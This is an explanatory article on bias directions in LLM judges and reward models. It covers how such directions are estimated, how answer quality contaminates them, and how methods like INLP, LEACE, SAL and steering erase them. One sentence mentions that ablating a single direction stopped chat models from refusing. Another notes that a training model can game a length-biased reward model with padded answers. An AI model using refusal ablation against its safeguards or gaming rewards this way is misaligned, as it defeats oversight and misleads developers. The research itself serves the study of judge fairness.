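# Does erasing a bias direction damage a model's judgment?

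## What a bias direction is and what judgment quality means

A model judge is a language model that scores or compares answers, most often ones written by other language models. Judges are cheap and fast, and developers use them both to rank AI systems and to train new ones. But they are biased, and many give higher scores to longer answers or to answers with an impressive name attached. One way to correct such a bias without retraining the judge is to find a direction in the model's internal numbers that tracks the unwanted cue and delete it. However, the same direction may also carry information about how good the answer is.

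### Activations and concept directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, a list of several thousand numbers in a mid-sized model. These vectors are the model's activations. Each layer changes the activations it receives from the layer below, and the model computes its output from the top layer's activations.

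Directions often correspond to concepts a person could name, while single numbers in the list rarely do. The idea comes from word embeddings, an older technique that assigns one fixed vector to each word. In the embedding that Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, "man" minus "woman" gives nearly the same vector as "king" minus "queen", so one direction seems to represent gender across many words. The linear representation hypothesis extends this to the activations of language models. It holds that a concept such as sentiment corresponds to a direction, and that how far an activation extends along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes this by treating the activation for a text that involves n concepts as the sum of the model's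 vectors cᵢ for those concepts, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. On this view, an editor can strengthen or weaken a concept by adding a multiple of its vector to h, which is called steering, or remove the component of h along that vector, which is called ablation.

Models learn these directions in training; nobody programs them in. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) attribute them to the training task of predicting the next token. The Golden Gate Bridge appears in training text under many descriptions and in many languages, and a model predicts the following words better if it maps all of them to one internal representation. They recount an experiment in which researchers found such a representation in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and forced it to ten times its normal maximum. The model then described itself as the bridge, which shows that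 the representation was driving the output and not merely correlated with it. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports an argument that concepts end up as straight directions because of the combined effect of next-token prediction and the built-in tendencies of gradient descent, the standard training procedure.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same. A model has far more concepts to represent than its activations have dimensions, so under the superposition hypothesis, described in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), the concepts' directions overlap. If so, erasing one direction also removes part of any other concept whose direction overlaps with it.

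### How judges and reward models produce a score

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts judges into two families. Generative judges receive a prompt containing the question and one or more answers, and write a verdict, such as a grade from 1 to 10 or the letter of the better answer. Developers fine-tune discriminative judges to output a single number per answer instead of text. When developers use that number to train another model or select among its outputs, the judge is a reward model.

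A judge's readout is whatever turns its activations into a score. In a reward model, the readout is short. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, studied five reward models and worked on the final-layer activation at the last token, which a component called the reward head converts into the score. The head is usually a single linear layer, so the score is r = w · h + b, where h is the activation and w and b are fixed by training. A generative judge has a longer readout, made up of all the layers above the edit and sometimes a page of written reasoning before the verdict. Both kinds of readout are trained on unedited activations, and unless someone retrains them, they have to work with edited ones.

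*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges that compare answers in pairs now rank chatbot responses, score model variants, filter generated candidates and triage documents, at a cost orders of magnitude below a human annotator's. Reward models supply the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a model learns to produce answers that score well. Fein and colleagues add that reward models are also used for automated red-teaming (searching for inputs that make a model misbehave), data filtering, and best-of-N sampling (generating several answers and keeping the one that scores highest). A flaw in a reward model therefore spreads to the systems that use it. If it overrates long answers, the model in training can raise its score by writing longer answers that are no more accurate. A reward model that can no longer tell good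 answers from bad would also pass that flaw on.

### Bias as a score that moves while quality stays fixed

A judge is usually called biased if its score for an answer shifts when something irrelevant to the answer's quality is changed. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) write this as a condition on the average of the score s: if a transformation T preserves the facts and logic of an answer x, an unbiased judge satisfies E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)], and a significant deviation is bias. A bias direction is a direction in activation space along which the model represents the irrelevant cue. Zhou and colleagues distinguish bias from plain error. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has misjudged the answer without responding to an irrelevant cue, so deleting a bias direction would not fix the mistake.

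Length bias is the most familiar case. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long with no new facts, so the right verdict was a tie. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which favoured the shorter answer. Xu, Zeng and colleagues tested fifteen judges, including newer models, and found that the bias was strong in cheap judges and absent in frontier ones. The bias also depends on what makes an answer longer. GPT-4o-mini always chose the more elaborate of two equally good answers, but marked answers down for obvious filler.

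To test the effect of claimed authorship, Xu, Li and colleagues put "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of an answer without changing the answer itself. Across nine benchmarks, the "GPT-2:" label lowered the average score Llama-3.1-8B gave by 0.38 points on a ten-point scale, while the "GPT-4:" label made almost no difference. A note attributing the answer to someone from a negatively perceived group, such as "an extremist", lowered the score by 0.94 points.

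The example of a candidate's name goes back to Bolukbasi and colleagues, who imagined a search engine ranking the web pages of computer science doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon University. Their embedding placed computing terms closer to male names, so if two pages differed in little but the name, the engine would rank John's above Mary's. The same test applies to a judge that screens job applications. Its score should stay the same when only the candidate's name changes.

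All of this assumes that quality stayed fixed, which has to be checked. Soumik found that four of five judges chose answers with markdown formatting (headings, bullets, bold type) over plain prose in 73 to 97% of pairs. Two human annotators chose the formatted answers only 57% of the time, which suggests that most of the judges' preference was bias and not a response to easier reading, though two people and 30 pairs are limited evidence. Xu, Zeng and colleagues prove that, under the standard statistical model of pairwise comparison, a judge that overrates elaborate answers can give exactly the same verdicts as an unbiased judge would if the elaborate answers were truly better. Only outside information, such as trusted labels or the same content written at two lengths, can distinguish the two cases.

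### Three things that "damage" can mean

An edit that removes a bias may cause a loss of general ability, meaning that the model gets worse at tasks other than judging, such as answering questions or writing fluent text. This loss matters most when the judge reasons in writing before it gives a verdict, or when the same model also does other work. It matters less for a reward model that only outputs a number.

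Loss of judging accuracy is a narrower term, meaning that fewer verdicts match a trusted reference, such as human preferences or known correct answers. Debiasing can cause it without editing the model's activations. One common remedy for sensitivity to answer order is to run each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and declare a tie when the verdicts disagree. On LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is clearly better but the other looks appealing, Soumik found that this lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%, because the forced ties discarded correct verdicts.

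The damage that is easiest to miss is a loss of discrimination, the judge's ability to separate better answers from worse ones whatever its overall leaning. *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (2026) measures the two traits separately in 16 models that grade videos. Leaning is the average severity of error that a judge assigns, and discrimination is the gap between its ratings of the worst and the best videos. An edit that takes one point off every score is only a threshold shift. It changes how many answers clear a pass mark, and so may change accuracy, but the ranking survives. An edit that squeezes all scores together is another matter, and a bias test can mistake it for a success. Suppose a judge scores four answers before and after such an edit:

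| Answer | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Good, short | 7 | 6 |
| Good, long | 9 | 6 |
| Poor, short | 3 | 6 |
| Poor, long | 5 | 6 |

Before the edit, length was worth two points and quality four. After it, both are worth nothing, so the judge has no length bias but also can't tell good answers from bad ones. This would happen to a linear reward model if the deleted direction were the one its weights w point along, because every answer would then get the same score. To check for this, Soumik added 25 pairs in which the longer answer was complete and the shorter one was cut off. A judge whose scores depended on neither length nor quality would show zero bias on the padded pairs but pick the complete answer only about half the time. The five judges picked the complete answer in 88 to 100% of cases.

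Results similar to those in the table have occurred in practice, though with instructions instead of an internal edit. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) gave judges increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations. On pairs that human annotators mostly called ties, GPT-5.5 had picked the answer with citations 50.5% of the time, and the stricter prompts reduced this to zero. The paper also tested 100 pairs in which both answers reached the correct conclusion but the one with citations left out a necessary supporting step. Both annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 of these pairs. GPT-5.5 always chose the complete answer under the plain prompt, but under the strictest prompt it did so only 2% of the time and otherwise returned a tie. The strictest prompt is a stress test that pushes hard for ties, so the next strictest is a fairer guide. Under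 that prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still chose the better answer in 71.5% of cases and called the rest ties. Accuracy on pairs with one plainly wrong answer stayed at 93% or higher, so testing only for bias and on these easy cases would have missed the loss.

### From word vectors to judges

This trade-off has existed since the technique was introduced. Bolukbasi and colleagues derived a gender direction from ten word pairs such as "she" and "he", and set the component along it to zero for words that ought to be neutral. The share of gender-stereotyped analogies among the embedding's top 150 fell from 19% to 6%, and scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely moved. But they noticed that a further step, which evened out pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather", erased the distinction that only "grandfather" is also a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation". *Lipstick on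 a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) raised the more lasting objection that such methods mostly hide the bias, because the distances between supposedly neutral words still reveal it.

In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues applied erasure to text classifiers. They trained a linear classifier to predict gender, removed the direction it used, trained another on what remained, and repeated this up to 300 times. They aimed for linear guardedness, meaning that no linear predictor of gender can beat a constant guess. They tested the method on a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. When the activations came from BERT, an early language model, the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised the right profession roughly halved, from 0.184 to 0.095. Accuracy also fell, from 80.9% to 75.2%, even though they retrained the readout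 after the edit.

Their second experiment, on the sentiment of tweets, suggests a possible reason. When writers of African American English and of standard English were equally common among the happy and the sad tweets, erasing the dialect lowered accuracy by one point, from 76% to 75%. When the split was 80 to 20, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Some of that drop is welcome, because the classifier had been using dialect as a shortcut. But 67% is well below the 76% that the unedited classifier reached when it had no shortcut to use, so the erasure probably also removed legitimate signal about sentiment.

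Researchers then began editing the internals of general-purpose language models in about 2023, first by steering and later by ablation. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues stopped chat models from refusing requests by ablating a single direction. Xu, Li and colleagues later steered three open models used as judges along bias directions. They could reproduce a biased score on a clean answer or bring a biased score back near its baseline, while random directions of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect. They intended this as a test of causation, not a repair. The experiment establishes that the directions control the score, but not whether a judge still ranks better answers above worse ones as reliably after losing such a direction. It also leaves open whether any loss in reliability comes from removing that particular direction or from the disturbance that any edit of the same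 size would cause.

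## How a bias direction is found, and what else it picks up

Before deleting a bias direction, a developer has to estimate it from examples, usually by comparing the judge's activations on answers with the cue and answers without it. But the estimate picks up every systematic difference between the two groups, which may include a difference in answer quality.

### Four ways to estimate a direction

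Difference of means subtracts the average activation μ₋ of the examples without the cue from the average μ₊ of those with it, giving d = μ₊ − μ₋. It needs no training, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. One can also train a linear classifier, often called a probe, to tell the two groups apart and use its weight vector as the direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that a classifier learns from every training example, not only the two averages, so it can separate groups that the averages separate poorly.

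Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) adjusts the mean difference for the variation inside each group. Its direction is w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where Σ is the covariance of activations within a group. The adjustment gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot within each group. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) observes that if the variation is equal in all directions, LDA reduces to difference of means. According to *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), when both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, LDA gives the best possible separation, and logistic regression, the most common probe, would find the same direction given unlimited data. With fewer examples than dimensions, a lightly regularised probe instead approaches the direction that leaves the widest margin between the nearest members of the two groups.

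The fourth estimator uses pairs, such as an answer and a copy with the cue added. It subtracts one activation from the other in each pair and takes the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most.

These methods can give different directions because detecting a cue is a different task from locating the change it causes. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, x and y. The cue adds 2 to x, and the answer's topic adds the same random amount to both. The group means then differ by (2, 0), which is the cue's effect. But a classifier can detect the cue more accurately from x − y, where the topic cancels out, so its direction is (1, −1). Projecting out that direction would change the cue's effect from (2, 0) to (1, 1), so the cue would still move the activation.

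Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that if a concept shifts activations along a fixed direction and nothing else changes, difference of means recovers that direction, while a probe may choose another that detects the concept more accurately. They trained image models to classify birds from photos in which the background always matched the type of bird, and added a penalty for relying on the background direction. The penalty worked better when they found that direction with difference of means than with the probes they tried.

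Different estimators can find very different directions for the same behavior. Researchers measure the difference with the cosine between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) looked for a direction that distinguishes cases where a model follows the user from cases where it follows the system prompt. Three estimators all separated the two outcomes cleanly, but the average cosines between their directions were 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30. Good separation is therefore weak evidence that an estimator has found the right direction to delete.

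Probe directions also tend to depend more on the particular sample than mean differences do. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) estimated directions separately on each half of a dataset. For English text in one small model, agreement between the halves was 0.86 for mean differences and 0.52 for probe weights. For Yoruba, agreement was close to zero for both methods, so mean differences aren't always stable either.

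### How answer quality enters the estimate

Suppose the activation for an answer is a sum of separate contributions:

h = h₀ + c·v_bias + q·v_quality + e

Here c is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if not, q is the answer's quality, and e covers everything else, which we assume averages out to the same value in both groups. Write q̄₊ for the average quality of the answers with the cue and q̄₋ for the average without it. Subtracting the two group means gives

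d = v_bias + (q̄₊ − q̄₋)·v_quality

The estimated direction d is the bias direction plus a quality term proportional to the quality gap between the groups. If long answers in a dataset are half a point better on average than short ones, then d = v_bias + 0.5·v_quality. When the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between d and the quality direction is 0.45. It would be 0 if the groups were equal in quality. More data from the same source won't remove the quality term, because the gap comes from the source, not from sampling noise. Any other attribute that differs between the groups, such as tone or topic, also adds a term.

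In a reward model with a linear head, the same contamination affects the score gap between long and short answers. If w is the head's weights, w · d is the average score of the long answers minus the average score of the short ones. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, show how misleading such a gap can be. They added typos to movie reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel. The first letter should have no effect on a reward model's score, but the gap between the two groups grew as they added more typos.

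A classifier trained to predict the cue will also use quality if quality helps, so it doesn't solve the problem. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a maximum-margin probe can use such features even when the concept's own features are enough. Suppose one coordinate encodes the concept perfectly, and a second coordinate, which encodes the task, matches it on the hardest examples. These examples are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A probe that uses only the concept coordinate has a margin of 1, while one that uses both equally has a margin of 1.41. Training therefore favours the second probe, and projecting out its direction also removes task information.

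To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the unwanted concept, so the classifiers did not use it. Removing the concept should have left them unchanged, but repeated removal with the method of Ravfogel and colleagues damaged them, and did so faster when concept and task were more strongly correlated. In one task, the classifier had to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words like "no" and "never". Accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation except zero. Stopping early was not safe either, because in a synthetic task the classifier relied on the concept more when its accuracy began to drop than it had before removal began.

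These experiments predate the use of language models as judges. They also removed many directions one after another, so they probably overstate the damage that deleting a single direction would do.

### Pairs with the same content

The quality term disappears if q̄₊ = q̄₋. The surest way to make them equal is to use each answer twice, once with the cue and once without, so that everything the two versions share cancels in the subtraction. The formula for the mean difference stays the same. Fel and colleagues did this with 64 birds, each pasted onto both a land and a water background. This is easy to do for judges when the cue is outside the answer, like a candidate's name or a note about who wrote the text.

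Length and tone are harder, because changing them means rewriting the answer. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change one attribute of a text and nothing else, and found that it also corrected typos. A reward model's score for one garbled review rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant. The score stayed at −5.6 when GPT-4o rewrote it again to start with a vowel, so the whole gain came from the corrections. They therefore compare the first rewrite with the second, since both have had their typos fixed. Measured this way, length affected the scores of several leading reward models much less than the difference in average scores between long and short answers suggested.

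Double rewriting works if the accidental changes are the same in both rewrites and add to the score independently of the attribute under study. Typo correction meets the first condition, but changes of length may often fail to. Lengthening an answer can add a useful explanation and shortening it can cut one, and these changes would not cancel. A length direction estimated from such pairs could still partly reflect quality.

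### Bias directions in three judges

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) is the most detailed study of bias directions in judges. The researchers took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, covering subjects from mathematics to social reasoning, and collected answers from six models. They then wrote a favourable and an unfavourable version of each answer for seven types of bias, which gave 63,000 altered answers. Seven judges scored them, and the researchers recorded activations in three: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. The table shows the average change in Llama's score from a baseline of 5.84 out of 10.

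| Bias type | Unfavourable version | Answer's own wording | Change, favourable version | Change, unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer opinion | Note that most reviewers disliked it | Same | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Author's identity | Note naming a disliked group | Same | −0.19 | −0.94 |
| Citations | "Citation needed" markers | Markers inserted | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Length | Condensed text | Rewritten | +0.16 | −0.60 |
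| Revision | Note that it is unreviewed AI output | Same | +0.77 | −0.57 |
| Source model | "GPT-2:" label | Same | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Tone | Emotional wording | Rewritten | +0.17 | −0.07 |

In four of the seven types, the answer is identical in both versions, so text quality can't explain a difference between them. For length and tone, the two types that needed rewriting, six graduate students compared 500 randomly chosen pairs. Their average ratings were within 0.06 points of "equivalent" on a five-point scale, though they judged the altered answer worse overall in about 6% of individual ratings for length and 5% for tone.

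However, the researchers estimated the directions only from pairs in which the score had moved by at least two points the expected way, reasoning that a cue without an effect leaves no failure to explain. This selection can reintroduce real differences in quality. For example, if 60 of 1,000 condensed answers really were worse, and the judge marked down half of those by two points but only 5% of the rest, the selected set would contain 30 worse answers and 47 equally good ones. Almost 40% of the set would then reflect sound judgment, and the human check on random pairs would not reveal this.

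Xu, Li and colleagues computed six directions for each bias. Three summarise the differences within pairs: the mean, the geometric median (an average that outliers affect less) and the first principal component. The other three separate two groups of activations, using linear discriminant analysis, logistic regression and a support vector machine, which looks for the widest margin between the groups. At layer 25 of Llama, the cosine between two directions was 0.91 or higher when both came from the same set of three, but only 0.55 to 0.65 when they came from different sets. The researchers interpret this as both sets finding a common axis, since unrelated directions in a space this large would have a cosine near zero.

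Contamination may partly explain the gap between the families. The three classifiers compare all the unaltered answers with a selected set of altered ones, so pairing no longer keeps the two groups matched. An answer can lose two points only if it started with at least three, so the answers the judge rated lowest never enter the selected set. The two groups may therefore differ in average quality as well as in the cue.

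Each bias also spans more than one direction. The first principal component accounted for 39 to 47% of the variance in the paired differences, and the first five together accounted for 83 to 89%, so the researchers describe each bias as a subspace of three to five dimensions. Deleting a single direction would probably leave part of the bias in place.

Projections onto the bias directions also predicted which answers the judge would mark down, with an AUC of 0.82 on three benchmarks held out of training. AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen non-failure, so guessing gives 0.5. A language model that saw only the text reached 0.62. Still, a direction that mixed bias with quality might predict low scores just as well.

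### Steering along the directions

In their steering experiments, Xu, Li and colleagues edited one layer at a time. Adding the peer-opinion direction to clean answers shifted Llama's scores by 3.43 points, the average distance scores must move to turn the original distribution into the new one. Random directions of the same size shifted them by 0.31 points on average. Across six cues, random directions had between an eleventh and a sixth of the bias direction's effect. Subtracting a bias direction from altered answers closed 52 to 62% of the gap to the original scores in the three biases they tested, or 45 to 54% when they estimated the direction on separate examples.

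In another control, Xu, Li and colleagues swapped in the direction of a different bias. For peer opinion, the swapped directions shifted scores by 1.38 points on average, compared with 3.43 for its own direction and 0.31 for random ones. The directions are therefore partly specific to each bias and partly shared. The researchers attribute the shared part to a common bias subspace, but a quality component present in all of the directions would produce the same pattern.

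The researchers intended steering as a causal probe, so they looked for the strength that moved scores the most under two conditions. At least 93% of outputs had to remain valid scores, and the ranking of answers had to be preserved at least as well as under a comparable edit to the text. The ranking requirement was fairly loose. In the most effective repair for peer opinion, the rank correlation with the judge's scores for the unaltered answers was 0.67. When they required at least 0.85, steering closed only 38 to 45% of the gap across the three biases. These correlations compare the judge with its own earlier scores, so they don't measure whether it still grades correctly. Steering adds the same vector to every answer, while ablation removes a different amount from each, so ablation may affect the ranking differently.

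## How the direction is removed

The simplest way to remove a bias direction d is orthogonal projection. Scale d to length one, u = d/‖d‖, measure how far the activation h extends along it, and subtract that component:

h′ = h − α(u · h)u

The strength factor α is 1 for full ablation, which makes h′ the closest point to h that has no component along u. At 0.5, half of the component remains, and at 2, the component changes sign.

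In a reward model with a linear head, the new score is r − α(u · h)(w · u). The edit therefore changes scores only if the head's weights w have a component along u. A developer could get the same scores by replacing w with w − α(w · u)u instead of editing the activations.

### Repeating the projection

Whether a single projection erases the cue depends on how the developer estimated the direction. In the earlier two-number example, projecting out the classifier's direction left a cue effect of (1, 1), which a second classifier could detect.

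Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a new classifier after each projection. Each round removes the direction wᵢ of the new classifier's weights by updating the edit matrix to Pᵢ₊₁ = Pᵢ(I − wᵢwᵢᵀ / wᵢᵀwᵢ), where I is the identity matrix. The rounds end when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

Each round removes one dimension. In the two-number example, the second round would remove (1, 1), which would erase the rest of the activation, including the topic. Projecting out the mean difference (2, 0) instead would erase the cue in one step and keep y, which carries the topic.

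### The condition for linear erasure

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why the mean difference works. Their version of linear guardedness covers every convex loss, a class that includes the usual training losses for linear and logistic regression. They showed that it holds exactly when the two groups have the same mean activation, or equivalently when every component of the activation has zero covariance with the cue. The last two conditions are the same because, if z is 1 when the cue is present and 0 otherwise, and p is the share of examples with the cue, then

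Cov(h, z) = p(1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋)

If the two groups have the same mean activation, no linear predictor has a lower average convex loss than the best constant guess. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every activation with its group's mean never raises this loss. If the means are equal, the predictor then receives the same input for every example, so it makes a constant guess. Conversely, if the means differ, giving a constant predictor a small weight along the difference lowers its cross-entropy, the loss used in logistic regression.

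A linear edit h′ = Ph + b turns the covariance Cov(h, z) into P · Cov(h, z), so it erases the cue if and only if P sends the mean difference to zero. A classifier's direction usually differs from the mean difference, so INLP needs many rounds.

### Mean projection, spectral removal and adversarial erasure

Mean projection is orthogonal projection with d = μ₊ − μ₋. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that a single mean projection removed gender from word vectors about as well as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP, and changed each word's nearest neighbours less. INLP scored better on some tests of word similarity and stereotyped association. But adding random projections after the mean projection gave the same improvement, so INLP's advantage came from deleting many dimensions rather than from removing more gender.

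Some cues have more than two values, such as the name of the model that wrote an answer. For these, Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, proposed spectral attribute removal (SAL):

1. Compute the cross-covariance matrix Ω, which holds the covariance of each activation component with each cue variable.
2. Factor it by singular value decomposition, Ω = USVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly they covary with the cue.
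3. Remove the first k of them, h′ = (I − UₖUₖᵀ)h.

Shao and colleagues choose the smallest k for which the first singular value is more than a set multiple of the largest one they would keep. If k equals the rank of Ω, SAL removes all the covariance and the result is linearly guarded. For a cue with two values, SAL is the same as mean projection. They warn that a classifier trained on the original activations may perform poorly on the projected ones unless it is retrained, and a judge's frozen readout usually is not retrained.

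R-LACE, from Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, treats removal as a contest between a linear predictor with weights θ and a projection P that may delete at most k directions:

min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(zₙ, θᵀPhₙ)

The method trains a predictor, with parameters θ, to recover the cue, and a projection matrix, P, to prevent this. Projection matrices don't form a convex set, which makes the problem hard to optimise, so the method also allows mixtures of them. Training repeats three steps: a gradient step that improves θ, a gradient step that changes P to make the cue harder to recover, and a correction that returns P to the permitted set.

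The researchers compared R-LACE with INLP on predicting professions from biographies. They used activations from BERT and retrained the readout after each edit. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy at predicting gender | Accuracy at predicting profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
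| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% |

Removing one well-chosen direction was enough to hide gender from a linear classifier, with a loss of 0.3 points. INLP lost 7.2 points, while R-LACE removed the same number of directions and lost 1.9, so the number of directions can't fully explain INLP's loss.

### Least-squares erasure

The zero-covariance condition fixes which direction an edit must delete, but not where the activations end up. Belrose and colleagues used this freedom to find the edit that moves activations least. Their method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), has three steps:

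1. Subtract the mean μ and whiten the activations, which means rescaling and mixing their components until each has variance 1 and no two are correlated.
2. Find the part of the whitened activation that lies along the directions correlated with the cue.
3. Undo the whitening on that part and subtract it from the original activation.

As a formula,

h′ = h − W⁺ΠW(h − μ)

where W = Σ^(−1/2) is the whitening matrix, Σ is the covariance of the activations, W⁺ reverses the whitening, and Π is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of W · Cov(h, z).

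Whitening gives the smallest edit because each component of the original activation is a weighted sum of whitened components, which are uncorrelated. A linear edit that erases the cue must remove the whitened components that correlate with it but can leave the rest unchanged. LEACE removes only those components, so no other linear or affine edit that erases the cue has a smaller average squared distance from the original activation.

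For a cue with two values, the formula reduces to

h′ = h − [a · (h − μ) / (a · d)] d, with a = Σ⁻¹d

Here d is the mean difference, and a points the same way as the direction from linear discriminant analysis. LEACE therefore moves each activation along the mean difference, but how far depends on the activation's position along the discriminant direction, which detects the cue better than the mean difference does.

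An example from Belrose and colleagues shows how this differs from orthogonal projection. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, q and q + c, where q is an answer's quality and c is the cue. Both q and c are 1 or −1, and the four combinations are equally common, so q and c are independent and the mean activation is zero. The mean is (0, 1) when c = 1 and (0, −1) when c = −1, which gives d = (0, 2).

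Orthogonal projection sets the second number to zero. For LEACE, the first number has variance 1, the second has variance 2, and their covariance is 1, so

Σ = [1 1; 1 2], Σ⁻¹ = [2 −1; −1 1], a = Σ⁻¹d = (−2, 2), a · d = 4

For an activation (x, y), LEACE subtracts [(−2x + 2y)/4] · (0, 2) = (0, y − x), which leaves (x, x).

| Quality | Cue | Original | After orthogonal projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
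| 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Both edits erase the cue, but the average squared movement is 2 for projection and 1 for LEACE. LEACE moves less because it keeps the part of the second coordinate that can be predicted from the first.

The difference can determine whether a judge with a frozen readout still works. If the readout takes the second number as the score, projection gives every answer 0, while LEACE gives good answers 1 and poor ones −1. Retraining the readout would remove LEACE's advantage, since the first number still encodes quality under both methods. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that projections which delete the same direction lead to identical predictions once an unregularised linear readout is retrained to its optimum.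 LEACE reconstructs values using correlations in the data it was fitted on, so it may put back the wrong values if new answers follow a different pattern.

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the same biographies task. LEACE was the only method that reduced gender prediction from BERT's activations to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close but was about a hundred times slower. With LEACE, accuracy at predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap in recognition between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the readout to the edited activations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158, so it recovered under half of the lost accuracy and undid about two thirds of the reduction in bias. BERT is small by current standards, but newer work still uses these methods as reference points. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* uses LEACE as its main eraser,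 and *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) derives LEACE's erasure condition as a special case of a more general framework.

### Neutral values and steering

Orthogonal projection sets the component along u to zero, but zero is not always a neutral value. If answers with the cue average 14 along u and answers without it average 10, zero is far from both, and the layers above may never have received such an input in training. Affine editing sets the component to a chosen value b instead:

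h′ = h − (u · h − b)u

A natural choice is the midpoint between the groups, b = ½(μ₊ · u + μ₋ · u), which is 12 in this case. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used this edit against race and gender bias in models that screen job candidates. To get u, they averaged each group's activations over all tokens, subtracted one average from the other, divided each component by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length one. Zeroing had worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B in early trials, but it left Gemma-3 models unable to produce valid answers. The researchers suspect the cause is Gemma-3's exceptionally large activations.

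Dividing by the standard deviation also turns u away from the mean difference, so projecting along u no longer makes the group means exactly equal, and linear guardedness is not guaranteed.

In a reward model with a linear head, using the midpoint instead of zero adds the same amount, b(w · u), to every score. This shifts the threshold but doesn't change the ranking of answers. The choice matters for generative judges, and for any edit below the top layer, because the layers above respond nonlinearly.

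Additive steering uses the simplest formula of all:

h′ = h + λv

Steering adds λv to the model's activations, where v is the direction and λ sets the strength and sign. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, computed v as the average difference in activations over hundreds of contrasting prompt pairs, and added it at every token position after the user's prompt. Steering every answer this way erases nothing, because both group means move by the same vector and a linear classifier can detect the cue as well as before. If a linear head with weights w scores the answers, every score changes by λ(w · v), so a long answer that outscored a better short one still does.

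Steering can remove a bias from a linear head if it treats the two groups differently. EleutherAI, the research organisation behind LEACE, describes a variant that uses the label of each example:

h′ = h + (p − z)d

When the groups are equally large, this edit adds half the difference between the two group means to answers without the cue and subtracts half from answers with it. It is the smallest edit, linear or nonlinear, that achieves linear guardedness. It could suit a judge whenever the developer can check for the cue directly, as with a note about who wrote the answer.

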